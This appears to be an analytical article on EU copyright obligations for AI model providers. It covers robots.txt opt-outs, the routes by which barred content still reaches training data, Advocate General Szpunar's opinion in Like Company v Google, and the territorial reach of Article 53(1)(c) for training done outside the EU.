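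A clause forbidding customers to infringe copyright is, on its own, weak evidence that a provider prevents infringing outputs. *GEMA v Suno*, by the law firm Bristows, describes a Munich judgment that held the AI music company Suno responsible for recognisable copies of songs. The court rejected Suno's defence that users' complex prompts had caused the copies. The prompts were simple and open-ended, although the claimant had repeated some more than 100 times. A provider could run similar tests and show the AI Office the results. For example, it could give a model the opening lines of 10,000 protected books and report how often the model continued with more than 50 words of the original.

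The complaints log may be the quickest evidence to check. If 200 publishers complained to a provider in the spring and none had an answer by August, having a contact address would not help the provider much. A provider that has not signed the Code would need comparable evidence.

### From the crawler's visit to the training set

Suppose a newspaper changes its robots.txt file on 1 March to bar a laboratory's training crawler. When the crawler returns on 3 March, it requests the file before any article, logs that it is barred and downloads no articles. If it had downloaded any that day, the laboratory could not have justified this by citing the February version of the file, because the technical standard for robots.txt advises crawlers not to rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours.

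The newspaper's articles can still reach the training set in other ways:

- **Earlier copies.** The laboratory collected 12,000 articles in January. Article 4(2) of the directive lets it keep copies for as long as text and data mining requires, but does not explain what happens when an opt-out follows. A training run in June makes new copies, so the newspaper could argue that its reservation covers them.
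- **Ready-made datasets.** A public web archive collected the articles with its own crawler, which the newspaper had not barred. The Code's promise to follow robots.txt covers crawlers that a signatory uses or has others use on its behalf. It leaves copyright law in force for data that third parties collected.
- **Reposts.** A blog copied some of the articles and has no opt-out. Robots.txt applies to a web address, so a crawler that obeys the blog's file will collect them.

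A careful laboratory would check all its stored data against its list of barred domains before the June run. It would delete the January copies and another 3,500 articles from the archive, then compare digital fingerprints of the deleted articles with the remaining data and find 400 reposts. It could then show the AI Office the newspaper's file as it stood on 3 March, the crawler's log, the deletion rule and the three totals. If it could not show how it handled the archive, the Office would learn little about the model's training data from the crawler's compliance.

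An opt-out added in July would come too late for the June model, since removing particular articles from trained weights is rarely practical. The laboratory would have to respect the opt-out in its next training run.

The newspaper might also want to stay in search results. Google lets websites refuse AI training through a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, without leaving its search engine. Cornelißen notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were planning in November to honour a shared robots.txt signal against training. That signal doesn't stop a chatbot from fetching today's article to answer a reader's question.

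### A policy is different from lawful training

The AI Office checks whether a provider has a proper policy, while courts decide whether the provider infringed copyright. Under Recital 108 of the Act, the Office should monitor whether providers meet this duty without assessing the training data work by work.

A company can therefore fail one test and pass the other. If it trains a model only on 19th-century books and has no copyright policy, it breaches Article 53(1)(c) but infringes nobody's copyright. If an engineer at another company ignores its excellent policy and downloads 5,000 pirated novels, the novelists can sue. Whether that company also breached the Act depends on whether it had put the policy into practice, for instance by checking where its data came from.

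Individual infringements can still be evidence about the policy. One missed opt-out among a million is probably a mistake, but a company whose crawlers ignored every opt-out for six months would struggle to argue that it had a policy for respecting them, even if it had written one down.

The remedies differ as well. The Commission can fine the provider or request steps to comply, but it cannot award a novelist damages. A court can award damages and also forbid further copying. The two routes can also apply to different organisations. *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out that LAION has no duty under Article 53 for its dataset because it does not provide the models that others train on it. A photographer could sue LAION, but the AI Office would have to address its questions to the companies that used the dataset.

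### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. The Hungarian publisher's case against Google gave the Court its first opportunity, but on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it leave the training questions unanswered. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) gives a second reason for this, besides the lack of evidence that Google had used the articles. The case rests on press publishers' special right over online uses of their publications, and in Szpunar's view training is not an online use.

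Szpunar addressed training anyway, for completeness. He accepts that it involves copying protected works, but considers that the text and data mining exception generally permits this. According to Cornelißen's summary of the limits, developers may not bypass technical protection or take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable ways to express an opt-out. He also accepts terms of use, provided current crawlers can reliably interpret them. He refers rightsholders to the training-content summary to check whether a developer respected an opt-out, which is optimistic because many summaries omit the list of domains.

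Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that retrieve news articles from the web to answer questions. Facts remain free to use, but a chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall, or if it reuses the wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent to its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. This affects a provider's copyright policy because Article 53(1)(c) refers to EU copyright law as a whole, including related rights such as those of press publishers.

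The opinion does not bind the Court, which usually follows its advocates general. The judges were beginning their deliberations on 3 November, and the case was still pending on 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) criticised the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. AFP, in *IA* (2026), expected a judgment within about six months, which would mean by around May 2027.

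Even then, the judgment may not settle the matter. The European Commission wrote in its reply to Parliament that the Court would rule on the exception in this case. But if the judges follow Szpunar and declare the training questions inadmissible, they will not rule on it, and his views on training will remain an adviser's opinion. A provider can cite those views in support of its policy, but should not describe the law as settled.

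### Training done outside the EU

Many of the leading developers are American or Chinese and may do all their training at home. Under Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. The recital's stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

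The objection is that copyright is territorial. A country's law normally governs copying within that country, so American law governs a copy made in Oregon. Getty Images had to drop its UK claim over the training of the image model Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training took place there. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, examines the problem in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025). According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he thinks the recital brings more confusion than clarity.

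The objection is that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Oregon, a policy can ignore opt-outs there and still comply. On this view, Recital 106 cannot add a duty to honour them, because recitals create no duties.

The better reply to this objection is that the Act sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, which it can do without making copying in Oregon an infringement of European copyright. EU law already restricts the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, even when the tests took place elsewhere. On this reading, a provider that sells its model in Europe must identify and respect European opt-outs wherever its crawlers run. The article's wording allows this reading, and the recital states it explicitly. Its weakness is that it gives an opt-out an effect abroad that the directive alone does not. A court might not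 accept that, but a provider that relied on the objection in its reply to the AI Office would be taking a considerable risk.

Suppose an American laboratory copies a French newspaper's articles in Oregon despite the newspaper's opt-out, trains a model there and sells access in France. The AI Office could treat a pattern of such conduct as a breach of Article 53(1)(c). The newspaper would still have trouble winning damages for the training in a French court, and a fine paid to the EU would not compensate it.

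The newspaper would be more likely to win if some of the copying took place in Europe, for instance on a crawler's servers in Ireland. Courts also disagree about whether a trained model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* contrasts a decision in which the court inferred from a model's outputs that it contained copies of song lyrics with the Getty ruling, in which the British court found that the model did not store the training images. If a model contains copies, distributing its weights in France brings those copies into France, wherever the model was trained.

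Szpunar's opinion discusses whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. He does this when addressing the hypothetical questions, on which he warns that some of his views are provisional. The Court's press release does not mention the discussion, which concerns copyright protection and so could not by itself decide what policy the AI Act requires. He is firmer on chatbot answers, finding that the press publishers' right can apply to them without violating the principle of territoriality.

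### What rightsholders, providers and Parliament want

Like Company argued that training fell outside the exception because it caused economic harm and did not serve scientific research, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The research argument is weak, since only Article 3 is limited to scientific research. The harm argument is more serious, because exceptions to copyright must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Szpunar found that training passes this test.

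Publishers also doubt that an opt-out gives them any bargaining power. A newspaper that depends on a company for readers may not dare to refuse that company's crawler. Schrepel's criticism of the opinion supports their doubt. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and writes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central assumption.

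Google denied infringement. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Google relied on the exceptions for text and data mining and for temporary copies. After the opinion, Google told AFP that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information and that publishers have many controls over the use of their content. The first claim omits the opt-out, although the second alludes to it.

In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues on economic grounds for keeping the present opt-out system. The brief estimates that the opt-out preserves €942 billion in potential additional EU output by 2035, compared with requiring developers to get permission first. Meta paid for the research, and the figure depends heavily on how much a permission requirement is assumed to slow AI development. Biga also warns that strict rules would drive developers abroad. This is less persuasive for the policy duty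 than for copyright itself, because a provider that trains its model outside the EU must still comply with Article 53(1)(c) if recital 106 is followed. Rightsholders should welcome at least one of the brief's recommendations, that opt-outs have clear and standardised machine-readable forms.

The European Parliament sided more with rightsholders. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, it found the current framework, including the AI Act, insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and dealing with infringements. It called for full enforcement, more transparency, easier voluntary licensing and fair payment.

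In its reply, the Commission shared these aims but made few firm promises. It said it would review the directive, including the exception, and explore new measures on licensing and enforcement. It was also finishing a study of a registry where rightsholders could record their opt-outs with digital fingerprints of their works. The registry could help with the newspaper's reposted articles, because a fingerprint identifies a text wherever it appears. The Commission also confirmed that the AI Office supervises every provider's copyright policy, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The reply does not discuss training outside the EU.

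On 29 September the Commission opened a copyright consultation that covers the use of protected works in AI, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The consultation closed on 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion.
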